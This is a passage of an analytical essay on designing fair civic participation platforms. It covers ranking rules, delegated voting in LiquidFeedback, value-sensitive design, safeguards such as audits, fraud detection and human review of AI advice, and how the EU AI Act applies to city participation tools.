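Suppose 100 residents take part and the homepage has room for three ideas. Sixty approve three playgrounds and nothing else, 30 approve only a cycle lane, and 10 approve only the late bus.

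| Ideas shown | Total approvals | Harmonic score | Residents covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three playgrounds | 180 | 110 | 60 |
| Two playgrounds, cycle lane | 150 | 120 | 90 |
| One playground, cycle lane, late bus | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each set scores higher on one measure. Harmonic scoring gives groups space roughly in proportion to their size, so the 30 cyclists get a third of the homepage and the 10 supporters of the bus get nothing. Coverage includes the bus, but gives its 10 supporters as much space as the group of 60. Grossi accepts that there is no single right answer, and argues that stating the definition at least lets people see which one a platform uses.

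He extends the idea to rankings. If 30% of participants agree on enough ideas, roughly three of the first ten should be ideas they support, and the same proportion should hold however far down the list one stops. Sorting by approvals, which put the late bus far down the list, does not guarantee this.

In practice the algorithm has to estimate these scores, because nobody has voted on everything. The late bus can count as representing ten people only if enough of them have seen it. Grossi also acknowledges that mathematics cannot predict how people will react to such a system, and that finding out requires empirical research.

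### Passing on a vote

Delegated voting, as in LiquidFeedback, is another way to deal with too many proposals. A participant can delegate her vote on a single issue, a whole subject area or everything, and take it back at any time. In the German Pirate Party, which had the largest installation, members voted publicly but under pseudonyms, so they could check what their delegates did.

*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the party's records from August 2010 to November 2013, which covered 13,836 users and almost half a million votes. Most voters held no delegations, but 38 held more than 100 at some point. Delegations became more concentrated over time.

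Having more votes does not always give a person more power. To adapt an example from Kling and colleagues, suppose three people have 5, 4 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs more than half of the ten to pass. It cannot pass without the person with 5 votes, who needs the support of only one of the others, and either will do. So the person with 4 votes has no more power than the person with 1.

When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes and recounted, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. Delegates who had enough votes to decide the outcome reversed it only about a third of the time. Kling and colleagues conclude that these "super-voters" used their power wisely.

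The recount does not measure the effect of delegation, because it assumes that everyone who delegated would otherwise have abstained, when some of them would have voted. It also leaves out the influence delegates have before the vote. According to Deseriis, delegated votes count towards the support a proposal needs to go forward, so delegates who hold many votes help decide what others vote on.

Delegates did not closely represent the people who chose them. Before delegating, members had voted the same way as their future delegates 61% of the time, compared with 51% for any two members. The system also seems to have favoured people who wrote proposals. Members approved about 80% of proposals when they first joined and fewer than half once they had voted many times. With delegated votes included, however, approval settled at about 70%. Kling and colleagues suspect that people with many delegations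 felt social pressure not to defeat a proposal, but their observational data cannot confirm this.

LiquidFeedback's designers argue that delegates have to remain cooperative because their supporters can withdraw their delegations. This is a real check, but it depends on supporters paying attention, which many of them delegated to avoid. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) replies to Kling and colleagues that even if super-voters behave responsibly, a more balanced distribution of power might still be better. Kling and colleagues themselves see no reason to assume that super-voters' restraint will last.

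*Algorithms for Good*, an article about the lessons of LiquidFeedback, says that well-chosen algorithms can create "a neutral platform between conflicting interests". The delegation rule is neutral in that everyone has the same right to give and receive votes, but its effects are not neutral, because it gave a few dozen members far more votes than the rest.

### Summaries, translation and moderation

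Somebody has to turn thousands of contributions into something officials can read. Noveck and colleagues recommend that Madrid use machine learning to group similar proposals and suggest an existing proposal to anyone who starts to write a duplicate. They cite CitizenLab, a Belgian company whose software sorts comments into topics by the words they share. (Noveck is an unpaid member of its board.) The Scottish Government's *Market research of existing Civic Technologies for participation* describes Fora, a platform for small-group discussions that uses automated translation and both AI and human analysis.

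Grouping would have helped the two proposals about dog owners, which were nearly the same. It might not help the cleaner, whose request for a late bus shares most of its words with requests for more buses at rush hour. If the software merges them, the combined proposal will have more supporters but won't include the late bus she needs to get home.

Language models can also write a statement on behalf of a whole group. Grossi urges caution about using them for this or for moderation. A model's output depends on so many parameters that nobody can in practice repeat the calculation, and he argues that it therefore cannot be justified to participants. He would often prefer a simpler algorithm, even if it gave somewhat worse results, unless the stakes are low. He thinks automatic translation could be extremely useful, but that it too would make the process somewhat less legitimate.

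His argument overstates the importance of being able to repeat a summary. Anyone with enough hardware can rerun a model whose weights are public, but they would learn little about why it left something out. Human summaries are no easier to repeat. At the Conference on the Future of Europe, Kantar Public's staff grouped ideas partly by hand, and another team would surely have grouped some of them differently. Repeatability matters less than whether participants can compare a summary with the original contributions and challenge what is missing.

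A method that anyone can repeat may still lose minority views. A simple program that reports the five most common topics would always leave out a rare request, such as one for a late bus, whereas a language model might include it if instructed to report unusual requests. To find out which method preserves more minority views, researchers would have to identify the minority's contributions in advance and count how many appear in each summary, including one written by people.

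## Value-sensitive design and who decides which values count

A team that checks a summary for missing minority views has already decided that minority views matter. Value-sensitive design is a method for making such decisions deliberately. Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as anything a person or group considers important in life in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. Their definition includes everyday things such as morning tea, but they concentrate on values with moral import, such as privacy, fairness and autonomy.

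Friedman and colleagues divide value-sensitive design into three kinds of investigation. In *conceptual* investigations, which can be done at a desk, the design team works out whom the system will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In *empirical* investigations, the team uses interviews, surveys and experiments to learn what the people affected think and do. In *technical* investigations, the team examines which values an existing system helps or hinders, or builds a new system to support the values it has chosen. The team repeats all three, and each can change the others.

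An early project dealt with cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The researchers first worked out what informed consent requires, including accurate information and a clear chance to refuse. Browsers in 1999 fell well short of this standard because they still accepted every cookie by default and didn't tell new users. The team then altered the Mozilla browser to show each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived. Trials with users led the researchers to add a criterion to their concept of consent, that requests must not distract people too much, because people who face too many are likely to stop reading them.

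### Whose values

*Direct* stakeholders use a system or its output, and *indirect* stakeholders are affected without using it. Friedman and colleagues say that designers often overlook the second group. Computerised medical records, for example, suited hospitals and insurers but took too little account of patients' privacy. In one project, researchers gave office workers a large screen with a live view of a public plaza, then surveyed 750 people crossing the plaza, who might appear on the screen. More women than men were worried about their privacy.

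One person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder. The night-shift cleaner is a direct stakeholder when she proposes a late bus on the budgeting site, and an indirect one when she walks home because other residents funded something else. Since almost everyone may be an indirect stakeholder in something, Friedman and colleagues suggest prioritising people the system affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat. This rule is sensible, but it is itself a judgement about whose interests count.

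The Value Sensitive Design website (*About VSD*) also distinguishes designers' values, stakeholders' values and the values that a technology explicitly supports. The programmers of the budgeting site may care about elegant code, the sports clubs about new pitches and the cleaner about getting home. The city might decide that the site should instead support equality between the residents who disagree about these priorities.

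### From equality to a requirement

"Equality" is too vague to program. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) describes a tool for making values specific, called a *values hierarchy*. The top level is a value, the next level contains norms that state what respecting the value involves in a particular setting, and the bottom level contains design requirements that a team can build and test.

The city first has to decide what equality means. It could mean that every vote has the same weight, that everyone has the same chance to take part, or that every group has the same influence on spending. Suppose the city chooses an equal chance to take part, and adopts the norm that no district or language group is shut out. This norm covers districts and languages but not age or disability, and it forbids exclusion but not lesser disadvantages. Someone could dispute each of these choices.

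The city could then write requirements like these, with invented figures:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The whole site is available in every language that at least 2% of residents speak at home | Compare the site's languages with census data before it opens |
| Speakers of those languages can register and vote without help | Ask 20 speakers of each language to try; at least 18 must finish within 15 minutes |
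| People can vote in person in every district | Check that each district has a staffed voting point, open on at least two evenings |
| No district falls far behind in turnout | Review the process if a district's turnout is below half the city's average |

Choosing the numbers also requires judgement. In a city of 200,000 people, a language with 3,900 speakers falls just short of the 2% threshold, so a requirement meant to include language groups would leave this one out. The test with 20 speakers can also mislead. If a quarter of all speakers of a language were unable to finish, the site would still pass about 9% of the time. Low turnout may mean that residents were not interested, so the last requirement leads to a review rather than an automatic verdict.

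Designers can also work upwards from an existing requirement by asking what it is for. The text-message code, for example, serves equality by preventing double voting, but it also shuts out residents without phones. Two norms that serve the same value can therefore conflict.

Van de Poel lists several ways to deal with such conflicts. The city could put everything on one scale and maximise the total, set a minimum for each goal, specify the goals differently, or look for a new design that avoids the conflict. Specifying the goal differently is probably best here. The goal should be one vote per person rather than one phone per person, so the city could also send codes by post.

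When stakeholders disagree, designers sometimes use "value dams and flows". They include features that most people want and avoid features that some people strongly oppose. The second rule in effect gives strong opponents a veto, which favours people who are content with the status quo. If the sports clubs strongly opposed a random order of proposals, proposals would still be listed by popularity.

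### UrbanSim

Researchers at the University of Washington applied value-sensitive design to UrbanSim, a program that simulates how homes, jobs and traffic in a region may develop over 20 years or more under different plans. Planners get the results as *indicators*, such as population density or the ratio of car trips to bus trips.

The team decided that UrbanSim should explicitly support fairness, accountability and democracy. It treated cheap housing, property rights, open space and short commutes as stakeholders' values, which the simulation should neither favour nor rule out in advance. This affected the code, because a model that can't represent walking is unfair to people who want walkable neighbourhoods, and modelling walking requires a more detailed map than modelling driving does.

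For accountability, the UrbanSim team published its source code and bug reports, and tested the model against historical data. The model used 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, to predict where jobs would be in 1994. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.917 with the actual figures, allowing for errors of one 150-metre grid cell. Friedman and colleagues do not say how well a forecast of no change would have done. It might also have done well, since many employers stay where they are.

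In *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy*, Friedman, Borning and colleagues (2008) describe how they then involved an environmental group, a county government programme and an association of estate agents. Each organisation got its own web pages to explain which indicators mattered and how to interpret them. The environmental group wrote about urban sprawl, and the estate agents about the supply of housing. These opinions were separate from the factual pages, as in a newspaper.

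The organisations could also request new indicators. UrbanSim had 23 on land use and property development but none on environmental impact, partly because of technical obstacles. The researchers added 13 indicators in response to the requests and to gaps they had found themselves, bringing the total to 54. Four of these 13 covered the environment, including greenhouse gas emissions.

The researchers refused to choose new indicators by majority vote, because an issue such as wheelchair access may matter greatly to only a few people. They weighed the organisations' requests against gaps in coverage and practical matters such as cost. But the researchers had drawn up the categories for judging coverage, and they preferred partners that had already published their views. Night-shift workers may have no organisation to speak for them, so they would probably not have had a page.

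Twenty Seattle residents, 15 of them graduates, tried the system in interviews. Everyone who gave an opinion thought it was useful for supporting diverse views, and 89% thought it was useful for democracy. But only 55% thought it would not unfairly discriminate if it were the only source of information on indicators. That was still far more than the 10–25% who said the same of any one organisation's pages.

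To the researchers' surprise, 71% also found the factual pages useful for *advocating* particular views. Facts and advocacy may be harder to separate than the designers assumed. These are opinions from a small trial, and nobody had yet used the pages in a major public decision, so the study can't show that they made planning more democratic.

### Three tools for e-democracy

Simon's *E-Democracy and Values in Information Systems Design* (2012) examines three kinds of tool from this perspective. The first is CitySourced, an app for sending the authorities photographs of potholes, graffiti and similar problems. Its makers promoted civic engagement and savings for taxpayers, but the city of Redlands, California, included "homeless encampments or nuisances" among the things to report. Simon recalls a photograph of a person lying in the street with the comment "not sure it's alive". She could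 no longer find the report and calls it anecdotal evidence at best.

The design problem exists regardless of that report. People needed a smartphone to report others, while homeless people could be reported without their consent or even their knowledge. The website then showed where they slept, which could expose them to attack. They are indirect stakeholders, whom designers using the method are supposed to look for.

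Simon's second case was open government data, where transparency can conflict with privacy. Nearly everyone involved accepts both values, but officials still have to decide whether to publish a particular dataset and in how much detail. People also want transparency about different things. In an American survey that Simon cites, older and richer people were more interested in public finances, and women were more interested in information about safety.

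The third case was electronic voting. Simon presents an argument by the philosopher Roberto Casati that voters can understand for themselves why a ballot box works. The papers mix in the box, which keeps votes secret, and rival parties watch the count, which keeps it accurate. With electronic voting, only experts can check either. Simon concludes that conceptual analysis may show that a tool should not be built. This conclusion is valuable because a design method could easily become a way of improving projects that ought to stop. But Casati's argument is stronger for a parliamentary election than for a vote on playgrounds, where a city might accept less transparency in order to reach people who can't get to a polling place.

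Simon did not interview users or build anything, so her paper shows that the method can help find problems, but not that it can fix them.

### Preferences and justified values

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that asking stakeholders what they value cannot tell "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims", as quoted in *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (Conwill, Levis and colleagues, 2025). Even if the city's survey accurately showed that most residents wanted the budgeting site in the official language only, that would be a poor reason to exclude people who need another language.

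Van de Poel agrees that designers should not accept stakeholders' values uncritically, since some people think it important to treat other races differently. He proposes that the people involved examine together whether there are good reasons for a value, and stay open to values nobody has mentioned. He denies that designers or their clients may simply decide which values count. Examining reasons together answers the objection that the method must accept whatever a survey finds, but people may still disagree afterward, and someone then has to decide.

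Manders-Huits therefore wanted designers to adopt an explicit ethical theory. Naomi Jacobs did so in 2020 with *capability sensitive design*, which starts from Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that everyone needs for a dignified life, such as bodily health. In *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies*, Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026) generalise the idea by suggesting that designers choose a political philosophy that suits the community they work with, take a list of values from it, then carry out the usual three investigations.

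Maocheia-Ricci and Law's example draws on Eva Kittay's criticism of John Rawls, who listed basic goods that a just society distributes fairly, such as income and freedom of movement. Kittay argues that he left out being cared for when we depend on others and being supported when we care for them. On the budgeting site, her criticism might lead designers to ask whether someone who looks after a parent with dementia can get to an evening meeting. But Maocheia-Ricci and Law only sketched the method and did not test it on a project.

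Conwill and colleagues used virtue ethics, which asks what makes a good character and a good life. They drew on Catholic Social Teaching to identify seven design patterns for social media. The 24 technology researchers and professionals they interviewed generally thought the patterns expressed the intended virtues, but the interviews can't show that those virtues are right for everyone.

Adopting a theory makes a design's moral basis explicit, but somebody still has to choose the theory. A charity can reasonably choose one that its members share, but a city would find it much harder to justify basing its budget on Catholic Social Teaching, or on Kittay's philosophy, to residents who reject it. Van de Poel similarly thinks the method should not be tied to one moral theory when people disagree about morality, and he notes that other critics accuse it of assuming *too many* universal values.

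A city can reject some preferences without a complete theory, because constitutions and discrimination laws already rule them out. Laws can be unjust, as Britain's old citizenship rules for the children of unmarried fathers were, but they give designers a public standard that residents can challenge. They still leave many questions unanswered. Pols and Spahn (2014), in *Design for the Values of Democracy and Justice*, found no general guidelines for designing for those two values and observed that design methods tend to include them without any theory of them.

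### Power over the platform

A design team can choose its values well and still be unable to act on them. In *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, Mattis Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021) argue that value-sensitive design pays too little attention to who controls the systems a product depends on. In 2017 Apple stopped iPhone apps from reading the addresses of connected devices, because some apps used them to work out where people were. This protected privacy but disabled apps that needed the addresses for legitimate network services. Apple's decision prevented the developers of those apps from choosing a different balance between privacy and usefulness.

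According to Jacobs and colleagues, the effect of power depends on how centralised the system is and whether a team is designing its core or an add-on. It also depends on whether others can block a decision beforehand or undo it later, and on which of the three investigations they can influence. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that small teams can't deal with monopolies without help from regulators.

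Power over a participation platform often lies outside the software, as it did at the Conference on the Future of Europe. Van de Poel mentions the related criticism that design methods encourage people to look for technical solutions to non-technical problems. For example, a clearer proposal form will not help the cleaner if the council does not intend to run a late bus.

Friedman and colleagues suggest in reply that designers who lack power can still show that a better alternative exists, so that citizens and politicians can challenge the claim that the original design was the only reasonable one. This works best when the commissioning body has to explain its decisions in public, as a city council usually does.

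### Whether the method works

After three decades, there is little evidence that value-sensitive design leads to better technology. Van de Poel says there seem to be few good examples of projects that used such an approach for several values from start to finish and then systematically evaluated the results. Jacobs and colleagues add that most practitioners do not repeat the three investigations throughout a project, although repetition is central to the method.

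Van de Poel also says there are no good ways to check whether a design embodies the intended values. This matters less if, as argued earlier, designers' duties depend on outcomes and not on the values a design embodies. The city can find out whether Somali speakers manage to vote without deciding whether its website embodies equality.

Passing that test would show that the site met its requirement, but not that the method had helped the team choose a better requirement. A fairer trial would give several teams the same brief, train half of them in the method, and compare how many residents each site lost at registration. A small budgeting site would be cheap enough for such an experiment. Until someone runs one, the best reason to use the method is that it makes designers write down decisions they would otherwise make without noticing.

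### Who may settle a conflict

People can divide along political lines even over how to sort a list. For *Affordances and Design Principles of The Political Left and Right*, Epp, Haapoja and Nelimarkka (2025) held four workshops with 13 representatives of five Finnish parties. They asked each group to design a service for discussing politics without the harmful features of existing social media. One group leaned right, two leaned left and one was mixed.

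The right-leaning group wanted posts with more support to rise, and compared this to Reddit. One left-leaning group rejected "likes" altogether because they encourage attention-seeking. The other kept them to encourage people but did not use them for ranking. All four groups wanted the service to verify users' identities. Epp and colleagues link the disagreement about ranking to the right's greater trust in competition.

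That explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. The only right-leaning group's members all came from the same party, and differences in age or experience of social media might also explain the designs. The politicians didn't attribute their choices to party ideology, so the link is the researchers' interpretation. The workshops do show that politicians can disagree about whether popular posts should come first, which the budgeting site's programmers had treated as a matter of convenience.

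Programmers have no special authority to settle that disagreement. They know better than most people how a random order would affect late proposals, but they are no better at judging whether helping latecomers is worth the inconvenience to everyone else. They can't consult the public about every button, so they will settle many small matters themselves. They should at least tell the city when a technical choice helps one group and harms another.

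The city's officials are answerable to the public, at least indirectly, but they have their own interests, and a participation platform may produce demands they would rather avoid. An elected council has a stronger claim. It debates in public, voters can remove its members, and it represents people who never visit the site. But councillors may also want to keep control, as the leaders of Podemos did when they asked for a 20% threshold.

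Participants have the most direct experience of the platform, and letting them set its values seems the most democratic solution. In Winterthur, 38 residents chosen by lot did this by deciding how much weight to give each aim of a cultural fund. But users who choose to join an open website are much less representative. Men greatly outnumber women in Decide Madrid's debates, for example. A vote among registered users about identity checks would also leave out everyone the checks had already turned away.

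Dividing the authority therefore makes sense. The law should set minimum protections that neither councillors nor participants can bargain away. Within those limits, the council should decide the larger trade-offs, such as how much proof of identity to require, and publish its reasons. Participants should be able to propose changes and force the council to respond. This arrangement will sometimes produce bad decisions, but residents will know who is responsible for them.

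Decidim makes its values more public than most platforms do. Under its social contract, organisations that use the software should keep the code open, let people trace what happens to each proposal, protect personal data and give people and proposals equal opportunities. An association oversees the project, and anyone can suggest changes to the software on Metadecidim, a site that runs on Decidim.

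This gives residents something to hold a city to, but Decidim is free software, so a city that breaks the contract can still use the code. "Equal opportunities" for proposals also has to be translated into norms and requirements, like any other value. The cleaner could argue that a popularity list violates it, while the city could answer that every proposal was on the same list. Suggesting changes to software takes time and some technical knowledge, so the people who shape Decidim are probably not typical of the people who vote on it.

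### Rules for choosing the rules

To choose a platform's rules, participants first need rules about who may vote and how to count the votes. Choosing those rules requires further rules, and so on without end.

The method voters use to choose a counting rule can determine which rule they get. In the earlier example, six of the ten voters want projects A and B, and four want C. If they know this when they choose how to count, the six will prefer the greedy rule, which funds both A and B, and the four will prefer the Method of Equal Shares, which funds C. The greedy rule wins by simple majority. If changing the existing rule takes two-thirds of the votes, neither group can change it, so the city keeps the rule it already uses. If the voters draw one ballot at random, Equal Shares has a 40% chance of being chosen.

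Choosing the rule before anyone has proposed a project would help, because voters would be less sure which rule favours them. It would not remove the problem, since a large sports club can usually predict that it will have many votes.

In practice, the regress stops at rules that participants did not choose. A council elected under existing law sets the first rules, just as the UrbanSim team drew up the first categories of indicators and hoped to let stakeholders revise them later. Every institution starts this way, so this is not a strong objection to participation. It matters more whether people disadvantaged by the first rules can help change them.

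Residents can usually vote to change a rule about how the site displays proposals. A cleaner can vote for a different order even if the present one hides her proposal for a late bus. But residents who can't register have no vote on the rules for registration, so an unfair registration rule can stay in place indefinitely. A city should not leave those rules to registered users alone. It could ask a group of residents, chosen by lot from the population register and invited by post, to review them every few years. The population register will also miss some people, but it will include residents who can't sign up for the site only because they have no phone.

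## Safeguards and how well they work

A panel of residents can review the rules for registration only if somebody has counted the people those rules turned away. Keeping that count is one of many possible safeguards, which take effect at different stages. Before launch, a city can change the platform's design cheaply but has to guess how people will use it. Once the platform is running, staff can watch real use, though some residents may already have lost out. The city can learn the most after the vote, but by then it is usually too late to help the people affected.

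### Before launch

An impact assessment is a written account of whom a system might harm, how badly, and what its operators will do about it. It is meant to catch foreseeable harms that nobody had yet considered, such as the effect of a popularity list on late proposals. The city should write it, because a supplier knows less about the residents and has a reason to report few problems. An assessment can't cover harms that nobody on the team thinks of. Amsterdam, for example, checked its welfare model for several kinds of bias, but not for bias related to whether applicants had children.

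Testing with varied users finds forms that some people can't complete. The platform team can run these tests, but it has to choose the testers deliberately. If one resident in fifty can't use the form, a random group of 20 testers will include none of them about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Inviting a few people who use screen readers and a few who have no phone would reveal more. Such a test shows whether people can register, but not whether they would if nobody had asked them to.

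The city can also recount the ballots from an earlier vote under several counting rules and see how many voters would get none of the projects they chose under each. Its election staff should do this before anyone submits projects for the next vote, when it is harder to pick a rule to favor particular projects. But a recount doesn't show how people will respond to a new rule. In Aarau, where residents knew that cheap projects would need fewer votes, they proposed unusually cheap ones.

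### While the site is running

Monitoring by group means comparing how many people in each group register, propose and vote. It can reveal a barrier that the tests missed, such as a translated page on which most visitors give up. The platform team can collect the figures, but someone outside the team should read them too. Monitoring doesn't cover people who never visit the site, and in a small group a large gap may be due to chance.

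Logs record what the software and the staff did, including who hid a proposal and when the sorting order changed. They make it harder to alter a ranking secretly and easier to settle a dispute. The supplier usually keeps them, so the city needs a contract that lets its own auditor read them. A log won't reveal that a rule is unfair if everyone followed it correctly.

Fraud detection looks for signs that one person has voted several times, such as many ballots from one device. Suppose 200 of 20,000 ballots are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ballots would flag 180 fake ballots and 396 genuine ones. More than two-thirds of the flagged ballots would be genuine, and many might come from people who share a computer in a library or a homeless shelter. The election office should therefore ask flagged voters to confirm their ballots instead of deleting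 them. Detection also can't stop a sports club from persuading 500 real members to vote for its pitch, because that isn't fraud.

An explanation tells someone why the city made a decision about her, and an appeal lets her ask for it to be changed. Both can correct individual mistakes, such as a moderator hiding a harmless post. The person who hears the appeal should not be the one who made the decision. Appeals work badly against harms that don't come from a decision about a particular person. The night-shift cleaner had nothing to appeal, because nobody told her that her late bus would be 600 places down the list.

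### Whether human reviewers correct biased advice

The evidence is mixed on whether having a person check a computer's recommendations is an effective safeguard. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

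Some of the professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals noticeably more careful. According to Gaudeul and colleagues, they followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased. Tossing a coin between two applicants would match the advice about half the time, so they were hardly obeying the computer blindly. But they did not resist the discriminatory model any more than the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

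The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, and some professionals overrode the model to suit these preferences. Human review thus brought back a bias that the model's designers had tried to keep out.

The experiment may be too pessimistic about reviewers whose job is to look for unfairness. The professionals who took part earned money by picking good performers, so they had a reason to follow the generic model, which predicted performance better than the fair one in the researchers' tests. In interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI.

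Explanations may not help much. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, describes an experiment in which a simple explanation helped more people notice that an algorithm was biased but did not improve their decisions on average. People can recognize bad advice without being able to correct it. For example, a moderator may know that the software wrongly hides too many posts by people writing in a second language, but not which posts to restore.

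The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child-welfare experts who corrected a computer's mistakes, but also failures in policing, medicine and criminal sentencing. A city can't tell from these examples how well its own staff will catch mistakes, so it should test them. It could mix recommendations it knows are wrong into the reviewers' usual work and count how many they reverse. It should include correct ones too, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

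### Whether a right of appeal helps

In the surveys of benefit recipients described by the Max Planck Society, researchers asked more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain whether they would wait for a human official (eight weeks in one example) or take a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongful rejection. People on benefits were less willing than others to choose the AI. Telling some British participants that they could appeal to a human raised their trust only slightly and hardly changed their view of using AI. Many British participants said they would prefer a human even if the AI were equally fast and accurate.

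So a city shouldn't expect an appeal form to win over people who object to the system itself. But the appeal in the survey was hypothetical, so the survey could not measure whether real appeals correct mistakes, which is their main purpose. Trust is a poor measure of that, because a city could raise it by advertising an appeals office that never reversed a decision. The number of successful appeals, how long appeals take and who makes them are more informative. If few recent migrants appeal, they may be content with the decisions, or they may not know they can challenge them.

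### After the vote

An outside audit, done by people who neither built nor run the system, may find faults that insiders missed or preferred not to report. Such a review can end a bad system, as it did with Nissewaard's welfare program. But one case can't show how often this happens, and audits that change nothing attract less attention.

The published reviews of participation platforms are informative but limited. The evaluation of Decide Madrid, for example, had no data on income, so it could not show whether poorer residents were missing. Kantar Public's report on the Conference on the Future of Europe was not really an outside audit, because the company had grouped the contributions itself. Neither document could show whether its findings made later participation fairer.

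Officials can collect proposals and then ignore them, and no audit of the code would find this failure. To address it, the city would publish who considered each proposal, what they decided and why, with a deadline for each step. The council has to run this process, because programmers can't answer for its decisions. Residents could then see when the council's reasons are bad, but the council wouldn't be obliged to have better ones.

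The city should also decide in advance what would make it stop using a feature. Otherwise the people who built it can keep asking for more time, and its opponents can treat any gap as proof of bias. The stopping condition should specify a measure, a limit and the amount of data needed. In the Amsterdam pilot, for example, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. If it wrongly flagged 15% of men, the city would have needed about 4,000 applications, half of them from women, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. It had nearly 1,600 after three months, and at that pace would have needed seven or eight months to reach 4,000.

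The city in the running example could adopt the following safeguards. The thresholds are invented, and a real city would have to justify its own.

| Likely failure | Safeguard | Who runs it | Sign that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents without phones can't vote | Send codes by post, and test this before launch | Registration office | In a random survey of residents, people without phones are no more likely than others to say they tried to vote and failed |
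| Nobody sees late proposals | Close submissions before approvals begin, and check page views weekly | Platform team | Proposals from the last week get at least 80% as many views as those from the first |
| A summary omits rare requests | List some rare requests in advance and look for them in the summary | Staff who did not write the summary | The summary includes at least nine in ten of them |
| Fake ballots change the result | Ask people who cast suspicious ballots to confirm them | Election office | Staff catch 18 of 20 planted test ballots, and at least 95% of the real voters they flag have their votes counted |
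| The council ignores the vote | Publish a page on each winning project, with a deadline | Council | Every winner has a decision with reasons within 90 days |

Each sign concerns what happens to people or proposals, since the existence of an appeal form or a monthly report proves little. The test with fake ballots must also check that real ballots are accepted, because the election office could catch every fake by rejecting every ballot. The office would also have to remove the planted ballots before the count.

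### When safeguards conflict

To find out whether a site excludes disabled residents, a city needs to know which residents are disabled. EU data protection law restricts the use of information about health, ethnic origin and political opinions, among other things. It treats age and sex as less sensitive, so cities can more easily check whether a site excludes people on those grounds.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, eases this conflict for AI by allowing organisations that provide or use AI systems to process such sensitive data to find and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or no longer have grounds to keep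 them. For most AI systems, the rule allows these tests but does not require them.

The permission covers AI systems, so it would not help a city test an ordinary registration form. The city could instead ask disabled volunteers to try the form, or run an anonymous survey. The regulation also bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data, which may make outside audits harder. Auditors might have to rely on totals from the city, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam.

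Openness can help people who want to manipulate a vote. In the earlier example of the Method of Equal Shares, project C lost because one of its supporters also approved project A and had to help pay for it. If she had understood the rule and guessed that A would win anyway, she could have hidden her approval of A and got both projects. (The Add1 repair would have funded both projects either way, but it does not remove every such opportunity.)

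The city should publish the counting rule, because residents can't check a count without knowing the rule. Publishing the rules for detecting fraud, however, would help people evade them. If the site announced that it flags the fifth ballot from any device, a cheat would stop at four. The election office could keep that limit secret during the vote, show it to an independent auditor, and afterwards publish how many ballots it flagged and rejected.

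### What the AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. The duties include testing data for bias, keeping logs and providing for human oversight, and many public bodies must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. These rules were to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas that concern cities most, including public benefits and voting. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

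The Act lists systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this to software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even if a caseworker then takes over. A city could not avoid the duties for high-risk systems by adding a human reviewer, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. Amsterdam's Smart Check would almost certainly have counted as high-risk. But the draft excludes tax remission, so the city's newer tool for advising on municipal tax relief probably falls outside this category.

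Systems intended to influence an election or referendum, or how people vote in one, are also high-risk if people are directly exposed to their output. The draft covers local votes, and attempts to change turnout as well as people's choices. Its examples include chatbots that argue for a candidate and AI tools that match voters with parties. It leaves out software that only counts ballots, and chatbots that neutrally explain when and where to vote.

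The draft's discussion of voting does not mention participatory budgeting or participation platforms. Most of the budgeting site would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. A list sorted by approvals is unlikely to count as AI, since under the draft even a voter advice tool does not count if it only applies fixed scores. A machine-learning system that ranked proposals would be AI, but it would lack the required intention if its makers only wanted to show visitors proposals they might like. The hardest case is a chatbot that asks residents their views and recommends projects to vote for. It resembles the voter advice tools that the draft includes, but it would be high-risk only if a budgeting vote counts as a local referendum.

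The draft came out on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy expected the final version by the end of the year. It welcomed the draft's examples but wanted explicit coverage of recommender systems tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. It also wanted to exclude AI that checks who is eligible to vote, because that purpose is administrative, though it accepted that errors could affect participation.

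That exclusion makes sense under a test of intention, but it would leave out one of the more serious risks to a participation platform, that a faulty identity check can stop people from voting without anyone meaning to influence the result. The Act's test is closer to Kroes and van de Poel's account of embodied values, which also depends partly on intention, than to a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. A city could therefore comply with the Act and still treat some residents unfairly.

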